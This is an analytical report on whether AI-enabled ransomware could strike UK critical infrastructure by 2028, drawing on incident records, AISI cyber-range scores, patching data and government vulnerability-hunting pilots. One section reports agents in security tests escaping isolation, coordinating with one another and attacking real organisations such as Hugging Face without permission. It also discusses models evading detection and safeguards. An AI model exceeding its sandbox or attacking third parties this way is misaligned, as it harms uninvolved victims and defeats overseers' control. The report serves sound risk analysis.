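| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Agent ran most of the attack | No, spying | Chemical firms and government agencies among the targets |
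| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Agent ran most of the attack | Yes | Unknown |
| 3AM, 2026 | Model probably did part of the break-in | Yes | No, schools are not on the UK list |
| Switzerland, 2026 | Agents carried out the attacks | None reported | Yes, two operators breached |

Criminals have used AI in a ransomware attack in Britain, and AI agents have broken into infrastructure operators in Switzerland. No published case clearly combines ransomware, AI and critical infrastructure, but the 2025 extortion campaign comes closest. If ransomware includes malware that only steals data for ransom, and if one of the campaign's 17 victims was important enough to count as critical infrastructure, then something very like the event the NCSC forecast had happened before it made the forecast. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic did not identify the victims.

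An affiliate could carry out the forecast attack with the model and techniques used in the 3AM attack, by choosing a hospital or water company with defences as weak as the schools'. Affiliates attacked hospitals and their suppliers long before they had AI.

### What the sources can see

AI companies can read what people type into their models, which gives them unusually direct evidence of misuse. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and the model's replies, while an investigator examining the victim's systems has to infer them from the results. But a company sees only the misuse of its own products, and no AI company can see what attackers do with an open model on their own computers. Claude appears so often in this record partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, and a company that published nothing would appear to have no problem.

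Sellers of security products can examine many kinds of attack, whichever AI model was used, but alarm helps their sales and being first with a discovery brings them attention. These incentives don't make them dishonest. Baciu clearly stated what Bitdefender could not prove, and Clark published timings that other specialists can check. But their conclusions deserve less trust than their observations. AI companies may also benefit when people hear how capable their models are, even when the news is embarrassing.

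Single percentages are the least reliable evidence. In October 2026 CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could cover anything from an agent that runs the whole attack to a spelling check on a ransom note. In 2025 researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security had claimed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. MIT withdrew the paper after Beaumont and others pointed out that it attributed AI use to gangs without evidence.

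The forecast depends heavily on the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI. Suppose there are 11 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by the end of 2028, as the NCSC's 2024 casework suggested, and each has the same independent chance of involving AI. If the share is 84%, at least one AI attack is practically certain. If only the JADEPUFFER and 3AM attacks count, out of perhaps 5,000 ransomware attacks worldwide in a year, the share is 0.04% and the chance of at least one AI attack among the 11 is under 0.5%.

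Both extremes are surely wrong. The higher one probably includes trivial uses of AI, and the lower one would be right only if investigators found and published every case. If AI did a substantial part of the work in one attack in ten, the chance would be about 69%. One in ten is a guess, but it no longer seems far-fetched after the rise the NCSC reported in November.

Better estimates would require investigators to check every ransomware case for AI use and to report when they find none. They would still miss some cases, because an attacker can slow an AI agent down to a human pace.

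## Tests of what AI models can do in simulated attacks

Researchers test what AI models can do by letting them attack practice networks, because records of real attacks show only what attackers chose to do and someone noticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most useful results. Its latest came out four weeks after Horne's speech.

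### How a test works

A practice network, or cyber range, is a group of simulated computers that experts set up to resemble an organisation's systems. Testers connect a model to it through simple software that lets the model issue commands and read the replies. They give the model a goal, such as taking over the whole network, and leave it to work alone. A run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its allotted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

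AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for them. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per run. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that its attack has seven steps. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network.

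Counting completed steps lets testers compare models that never finish an attack. But the steps differ in difficulty, and the count doesn't measure damage. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps may have done no damage if it stops before it reaches anything valuable.

### How the scores rose in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected users, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The May scores below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5's first result comes from dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

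| Model and date of result | The Last Ones: full solves | Average steps, of 32 | Cooling Tower: full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | None | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | – | None |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July to August | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |
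| Leading US models, by August | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 | – |

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences reliably. If a model had a steady 45% chance of success, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. The rise in average steps from 16 to 28.5 within a few months is much less likely to be luck.

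The models also got further with more computing. They were still making progress when they reached the 100 million token limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would take them further. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price, taking over a network like this would cost about $850 even if a model succeeded only once in ten tries, though a real victim might notice the nine failed attempts.

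AISI also runs a large set of shorter tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

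If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 46-fold between Horne's speech and the end of 2028, or about tenfold if it doubled every eight months. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. The test can also barely measure further progress at the top of its range, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

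### Zero Energy

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security design. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

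On AISI's hardened cyber range, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

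Twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, though they don't prove that it never fails. The cost would hardly matter to criminals who demand hundreds of thousands of dollars. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Their performance is close to the fully automated advanced attack that the NCSC had called unlikely by 2027, but it took place on a practice network.

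Zero Energy was easier than its designers intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest patches.

These gaps bear on a disagreement about how dangerous the Astra models are. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, its rating for a model that can, without human help, create working zero-day attacks on many hardened real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy had good defences with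 some holes. Most real companies' defences have holes too, so the dispute matters less for the forecast than it seems.

### Office networks and industrial systems

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower, but this is only weak evidence that OT is harder for AI. In April the earlier version failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part of the range, so that failure doesn't measure its skill with industrial controls. The two ranges also differ in design, and Cooling Tower's seven long steps may take more skill than the 32 short ones in The Last Ones.

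AI models score higher in tests that focus on industrial equipment. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models in an isolated OT laboratory in 2026. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant explored its systems for a week before they stopped the turbine. Some of that week may have been deliberate waiting, and a laboratory has no operators to reset the machine, but unfamiliar equipment slowed the models down very little.

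The security company Frenos tested only how well AI models can plan attacks. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and had them work out the steps of an attack, with 2,520 attempts at complete plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considered equally advanced succeeded only 18 to 32% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check why their results differed. Claude could also help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water companies use, according to a report covered in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

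Attack plans can fail on real machinery. Industrial equipment sometimes crashes when it receives unexpected commands. In a practice range, the tester just restarts it. In a water plant, a crash could interrupt the supply even if the attack failed, which makes a clumsy agent more dangerous to the public.

The office network results matter most for the ransomware forecast, because a model that can take over a company's office network already has most of the skill needed for an attack like the one on Synnovis. The OT tests are more relevant to Horne's images of failing lights and opened sluice gates.

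### How much AI helps a person

Most of the AISI tests measure a model working alone, but a criminal may only want help. AISI therefore commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI models help people carry out attacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models and compared the two groups' success at three practice attacks.

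The AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but the results were generally not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and about half would normally finish, chance would produce a gap of at least 18 points about one time in ten.

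The models also refused to answer some questions from half of their users. They helped novices mostly at the start, by teaching them basic skills and perhaps motivating them to continue.

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models that are now old. Participants had eight hours and mostly failed. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person typed simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge, and occasionally restarted a frozen program.

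The two studies' findings are compatible because the tools changed. A novice using a chatbot still has to carry out each stage it explains, while an agent does the work itself. RAND's trial is good evidence that AI in 2025 did not turn beginners into capable attackers, but it provides little evidence about beginners with agents in 2027.

AI agents may help experts more than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Overall, teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams, and among elite teams the figure rose to 4.1 times. Less skilled teams gained less. The figures were published by the company that ran the contest. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been better to begin with. If even half of the advantage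 came from AI, an experienced ransomware affiliate would have more to gain than a newcomer.

### Tests that reached real victims

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained unplanned access to real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

In the largest case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said Astra played no part. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

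AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems during a test in which the agents had internet access. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took action against real people and organisations without permission. That rate, about 8%, measures how often agents acted without permission, not how often they would succeed if a criminal told them to attack.

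The incidents weaken the objection that success on a practice network means little outside it, because the models broke into real organisations despite whatever defences they had. In most cases, though, the models used basic methods, such as passwords that somebody had left exposed. This shows that they can exploit carelessness on real networks, as the NCSC saw attackers' agents doing that autumn. It is much weaker evidence that a model could repeat Zero Energy against a well-run company.

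### What the practice networks lack

The most important thing missing from these tests is a security team. The Last Ones has no defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and disconnect the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to do both. The security company Alias Robotics built an automated defender that closed ports and changed rules during attacks. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that this defender cut the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%. Alias Robotics promotes such defences, and the range is too wide to predict how well one would protect a hospital.

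In April AISI noted that its ranges also do not penalise models for setting off alerts, so a model can try everything. Progress appears to have been slowest in avoiding detection. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's score for network attacks reached 100%. As a rough illustration, an agent with a 52% chance of avoiding detection at each of four points in an attack would go unnoticed about 7% of the time.

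Tests on practice networks with some defences support this. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on eight networks with 156 computers, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, some of them with decoys and security software. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex programming agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it detailed hints. The agents sometimes altered their code to get past security software, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones would probably score higher.

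How much an alarm matters depends on the attacker and on whether anyone is monitoring the network. A ransomware gang needs only a few hours before anyone reacts, and unlike a spy, it can move on to another victim if it is detected. A small water company may have nobody watching its network at night.

Real networks are also messier than Zero Energy's, which had no cloud services, no employees and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. Unfamiliar systems could confuse an agent, but forgotten accounts and unsupported machines give it more ways in, and employees can fall for deceptive messages. Tests on a clean network therefore probably understate the danger to organisations with a lot of legacy technology.

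The tests also understate what attackers could do because AISI used simple software to run the models, limited their budgets, and had no expert step in when a model got stuck. A gang could use better software, set larger budgets, and have an expert help.

Turning off the safeguards has the opposite effect, at least for attackers who use commercial models. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are hard to convert into a chance of stopping an attack. Someone who needs only one forbidden answer can keep rephrasing the question, but someone who needs dozens in a row would have a much harder time, and OpenAI might ban the account first.

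The tests probably overstate the danger to an operator with modern systems and staff who respond at any hour, but they may understate it for one with old equipment and nobody on duty.

### When criminals could download the same ability

A criminal can avoid refusals and bans by running an open-weight model on private computers. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

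AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The gap was therefore larger on long attacks, though AISI considers that result less reliable because it has few ranges to test on.

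Kimi K3 appeared in July, and its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by the 27th. Its average of 17 steps was slightly better than Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. However, the lag varies by task. In a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading models did so in 20 on average.

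GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. A downloadable model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027 if open models lag by 4 to 7 months, or in September 2027 if they lag by ten. Both estimates leave more than a year until the end of 2028. The lag could grow, since AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones, and developers may decide not to publish models that can attack this well. Attackers would also have to pay for the computers needed to run a very large model, but a successful gang could easily afford to rent them.

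Criminals don't have to wait for an open version of Astra to attack weaker targets. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If one in ten is its true success rate, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Access brokers already sell such access to ransomware gangs.

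## Counts of flaws found, patched and exploited

Horne's central claim was that people can now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Discovery has clearly risen, but the evidence that exploitation has risen is weaker. Much of the evidence since his speech concerns careless set-ups that could have been found without AI.

### The life of a flaw

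A flaw usually starts as a programmer's mistake and can sit in released software for years without harming anyone. The danger depends on who finds it. A researcher will normally tell the software's maker privately and allow time for a patch, often about 90 days, while a spy or criminal will keep the flaw secret and use it as a zero-day.

Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed, then work out how to attack machines that still run the old version. Each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

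| Stage | Who can attack | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the flaw | Nobody | Both sides find it sooner |
| Someone has found it, but no patch exists | The finder, and anyone else who finds it | Two people are more likely to find the same flaw, but the maker can write a patch faster |
| A patch exists, but the owner has not installed it | Anyone who can work back from the patch | Attackers need less time and skill |
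| The owner has installed the patch | Nobody, by that route | None |
| No patch will ever come | Anyone who knows of the flaw, indefinitely | More such flaws become known |

The last row describes legacy technology. A patch for the current version of a program can make an old, unsupported version more dangerous, because the two often share code and the patch shows attackers where to look.

### What the discovery figures count

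Horne said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Since February 2024, the project's developers have added almost any fixed bug that might affect security to the public list of vulnerabilities, because they cannot know how people will use the kernel. They added more than 3,000 entries in 2024, an average of at least 250 a month. If Horne used the same entries, a thousand in a month is up to four times the 2024 rate. Many of these flaws won't matter to a given organisation, for instance because they affect a device its servers do not have.

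His other figure, hundreds of fixes in a single update, is harder to judge because he named no company. Oracle's quarterly updates contained more than 300 fixes years before AI could find many flaws, because each update covers many products. Microsoft's monthly updates mostly fixed about 60 to 170 flaws in 2025, so several hundred in one month would be a clear increase.

Other evidence suggests that AI is behind much of the increase. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in major operating systems and web browsers. Counts of patches are better evidence than counts of findings, because an AI model can quickly produce many mistaken reports, while a patch normally means that a developer looked at the report and agreed that something needed fixing.

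In May 2026 the British agency told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", which had arrived by October. SQ Magazine describes it as a surge of updates for open-source, commercial and online software as AI finds more weaknesses. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, expected skilled attackers to use AI to find hidden flaws faster too.

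### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two critical flaws that AI-assisted researchers found shortly before Horne's speech were in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages. About 70% of the world's websites use it. ABC News reported that an attacker could in theory have used the flaws to control a web server without a password. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*).

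The NCSC published its warning, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, before the patch was ready. The patch was due at 3pm on 21 October, possibly earlier. The agency told organisations to find every system running any version of PHP, starting with those that face the internet, and to watch them for malicious activity. It told those that could not update a system at once to consider taking it offline.

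Such advance notice lets organisations have staff ready, but attackers also learn from it that there is something valuable to find. Kelly reports that somebody published a working attack method online in the same week, before the developers issued the fixes. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline on the day of the release, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). Going offline keeps the data safe, but it affects someone trying to renew a permit that day much as a successful attack would.

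Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said advanced AI had found them before attackers did. Nobody can be certain that attackers hadn't found them first, because the flaws had been in the software for years and a careful spy who used them might have left no trace. Even if OpenAI is right, defenders lost their lead once the method was public.

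The 70% figure is the share of sites that use PHP, and an attacker could have broken into a smaller share. Many small sites belong to customers of hosting companies, which can update thousands of them at once. Others run versions that the PHP developers no longer support, such as PHP 7, for which support ended in 2022. The owner of a PHP 7 site may have to pay someone to rewrite parts of it before moving it to a version with the fix.

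According to ABC News, the NCSC thinks states and criminals are more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The PHP flaws don't necessarily contradict that view, because researchers found them. Criminals have less reason to spend money looking for new flaws when so many old ones remain unpatched.

### Project Dromos and the £13,000 test

The government has also been searching its own software for flaws. In the review, the NCSC described Project Dromos, which began as a planned four-week pilot and then moved into live government environments. There, AI found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", Martin reported.

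*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how such a search works. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search code that the government had already published. The teams chose their own methods. One team put each codebase through six AI stages, with each later stage challenging the findings of the one before, and a person then checked the results. Another ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate what the scanners flagged, including whether several small weaknesses could be combined in an attack.

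In a month they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protected against them in another way. Others were new and critical. One allowed an outsider to run code on the government's automated system by posting a specially written comment on a public code page. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

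Ministers and newspapers have since quoted several different totals:

| When | Figure | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 407 findings, reported as "400+" | Nine organisations, public code |
| October 2026 | 500 vulnerabilities | Government, according to a minister |
| November 2026 | "Hundreds" of potential issues | Live government environments |
| December 2026 | 1,352 findings | 18 departments, 548 code repositories, two pilots |

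The June total comes from the centre and from Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. The December total comes from Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, after The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) made it widely known.

The figure of 500 comes from the minister Kanishka Narayan, who described a £13,000 test that found 500 public-sector flaws (Fisher, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan warns UK on AI risks and 500 new vulnerabilities*). He was almost certainly referring to the same month of work, since the price is identical. It is less clear why he gave the number as 500. He may have rounded up loosely, used a later count, or confused the findings with the 548 repositories (collections of code) that the pilots examined.

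The £13,000 test was probably the first Dromos pilot. Both lasted about four weeks and led to a second phase with more departments and private code. However, the centre never uses the name Dromos in its account, and Chapman credits the pilots to the Government Cyber Unit. If the test and the pilot are the same, and if the December total includes the original 407, the second phase produced 945 findings.

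The models cost £13,000, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. If a specialist who costs £400 a day needed half a day to check each finding and arrange a repair, the staff time would cost about £81,000, six times as much as the models. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can check them.

The centre also found that how a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used, and that many models near the frontier perform about equally well at scanning code. This helps councils with small budgets, but also ransomware gangs, which can read the same public code, can easily afford £13,000, and would not have to wait for a downloadable version of the newest model. A gang would know less than the department about how the code runs and what other protections surround it, so more of its findings would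 prove unusable.

Outsiders cannot tell how worrying the 1,352 findings are because, as Chapman notes, the government has published no breakdown by severity or department. It has said that departments fixed all the critical ones, but that leaves unclear how many of the others remain unfixed. An average of two or three findings per repository does not seem shocking for large, old organisations. The count also depends heavily on how thorough the search is, and a department that never took part would have no findings.

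### How many flaws attackers use

Most flaws never lead to a known attack. CISA, the American cyber security agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It added 187 in 2023, 186 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Companies and researchers published roughly 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025, about 200 for each one added to the catalogue. Some of the additions were flaws discovered years earlier. The security company VulnCheck, which draws on more sources, counted almost 900 newly exploited flaws that year, equivalent to less than 2% of the number published.

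If attackers use so few flaws, finding many more won't necessarily lead to a jump in exploitation. A gang with ten reliable ways into company networks gains little from an eleventh. This may explain why experts had not seen exploitation rise along with discovery when Horne spoke. It also suggests that his discovery figures were weaker evidence of coming attacks than they seemed.

But these catalogues would miss some kinds of increase, because they count flaws rather than victims. If criminals used one PHP flaw to break into a million websites, the catalogue would gain one entry, the same as if they had broken into only one. An AI agent that can try an old flaw on many more targets could therefore do a lot of damage without changing the yearly count.

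The speed of attack has changed much more than the number of flaws exploited. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days by 2023. In VulnCheck's data for 2025, nearly three in ten newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were made public.

AI is very unlikely to have caused the fall from 63 days to five, because the models of 2023 were poor at this kind of work. Skilled people and automated scanning caused it. Newer models could let less skilled attackers work at the same speed, since the leading models took full control of the target program in about half of the British and American tests with known flaws.

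On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which is newer evidence on exploitation. The rise supports Horne's warning in general but only partly fits his argument about vulnerabilities. The attackers relied on weaknesses such as exposed passwords. Organisations had tolerated these weaknesses, but most would never appear in a catalogue of software flaws and no patch would remove them. Attacks by AI agents can therefore rise while the exploitation of newly discovered flaws stays flat, and this may have happened in the autumn of 2026.

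In late November, a cyber attack also affected the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took systems offline as a precaution. Chapman reports indications that the attackers may have used AI tools, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered a review of the government's defences. Government is a listed critical sector, so the case would matter a great deal for the 2028 forecast if investigators found both AI-powered malware and ransomware. For now, the evidence of AI use is too weak to count the case.

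### How many machines are still open when the attack comes

The sooner attackers exploit a flaw after its patch comes out, the more machines are still vulnerable. Suppose that a patch comes out on day 0 and that owners fix half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/30, which is 98% on day 1, 89% on day 5 and 50% on day 30.

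Thirty days may be too low an estimate of how long organisations take to fix flaws. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, which they had the most reason to fix quickly. The table also includes a much faster organisation.

| Time to fix half the machines | Open on day 1 | Open on day 5 | Open on day 30 |
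|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 days | 87% | 50% | 2% |

In the 30-day row, the share of open machines rose by 39 percentage points when the typical delay fell from a month to five days. A further fall to one day would add only nine points. If AI helps attackers mainly by making them faster, they have little left to gain against organisations that patch at this rate. They have more to gain from reaching more of those open machines.

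An organisation that fixes half of its open machines every five days still has 87% of its machines open on day 1. But at that rate a machine stays open for only seven days on average, compared with 43 days if the organisation fixes half every 30 days. An attacker who cannot try every target on the first day will therefore find far fewer left. Patching within days is too slow against an attack on day 1. The options in that case are automatic updates, other protections or switching the system off, as the NCSC advises.

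The formula assumes that every machine eventually gets its patch. If 10% are legacy machines that will never get one, 21% of all machines are still unpatched after 90 days, instead of 12.5%. After a year, the legacy 10% are still unpatched, while an organisation without legacy machines has almost none left to patch.

### Safer software or a longer queue

The hopeful view is that attackers can no longer use a flaw once it has been found and fixed. The NCSC's director of operations told a conference in June 2026 that the latest models gave security teams a chance to "get ahead" of threats (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*). The models were "democratizing" practice attacks, which used to require expensive specialists.

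Fixing a flaw improves safety more if an attacker would otherwise have found it. RAND researchers studied about 200 zero-days in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of them in a year. At that rate, most newly fixed flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden for a long time, and publishing a patch might help attackers by revealing them. But people were doing the searching then. If researchers and criminals now run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which makes early fixes more useful than before.

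Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, argues in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026) that attackers can fail 997 times out of 1,000 and still win, while a defender who installs one bad patch can stop a company from paying its staff. Defenders therefore wait for tests, approvals and meetings. Ellis also describes a system that patching cannot reach, an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated other software on it, which depends on something older than the iPhone.

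Ellis offers no data, and his claim that defenders will not catch up unless they change their approach is too broad. Phones and web browsers already install most updates automatically. For such software, faster discovery of flaws probably makes people safer within days or weeks.

His description fits hospitals and factories much better. A hospital trust whose staff can test and install 40 updates a month would keep up if 30 arrived, but if 60 arrived every month, the backlog would reach 240 after a year. The workload depends on the number of updates, though, rather than the number of flaws. The thousand Linux fixes came bundled into a much smaller number of kernel releases, and installing one release applies every fix in it. The wave of patches is therefore less overwhelming than the wave of flaws, provided that makers keep bundling fixes and emergencies like the one with PHP stay rare.

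Organisations can also reduce the backlog of flaws by prioritising them. The guidance that the NCSC reissued in May tells organisations to update by default, know what equipment they have and deal with the most serious flaws first. If attackers use only one or two flaws in a hundred, good prioritising could save a great deal of work, but nobody knows in advance which flaws those will be. Tools that try out an attack may help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that Microsoft has built teams of AI agents that find flaws and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the government's plans, which include a national centre for finding vulnerabilities, depends on execution as well as technology.

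So the same discovery can make one organisation safer and another less safe. A company whose software updates itself benefits almost immediately, while one that patches by hand is less safe for some weeks after each release and safer later, if it keeps up. Neither sorting nor faster testing helps with a machine whose maker has stopped issuing patches, and Britain still has many such machines. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls effective security controls the best defence as more flaws are discovered. For an old hospital scanner, that could mean cutting it off from the internet and most of the hospital's network, so that even an attacker who knows all its flaws cannot reach it.

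## Surveys and audits of outdated technology in the UK

Horne repeated his charge of "tech on the cheap" in a BBC interview in early December. He said the country had piled new technology on old without keeping it current (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). He told the leaders of large organisations that if they had no renewal programme reporting to the board, they should have one "by Monday lunch".

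The charge is easiest to test in central government, because auditors can demand its records. Private companies run much of the country's critical infrastructure, and outsiders know far less about their equipment.

### What inspectors found in central government

The fullest evidence comes from *Government cyber resilience*, a January 2025 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. It drew on GovAssure, a scheme in which departments and their agencies assess important computer systems against an NCSC framework. Independent reviewers then check many of the answers. In the first year, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems they considered critical, and reviewers checked 58 of them.

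Several basic controls were weak across government, including tracking equipment, monitoring systems for signs of an attack, and planning the response. In April 2024 officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

The reviewers also found that departments, especially the less well-protected ones, had largely overestimated their own resilience. Specialists made this mistake even though they knew an inspector was coming, so other organisations' descriptions of their own security are probably too favourable as well.

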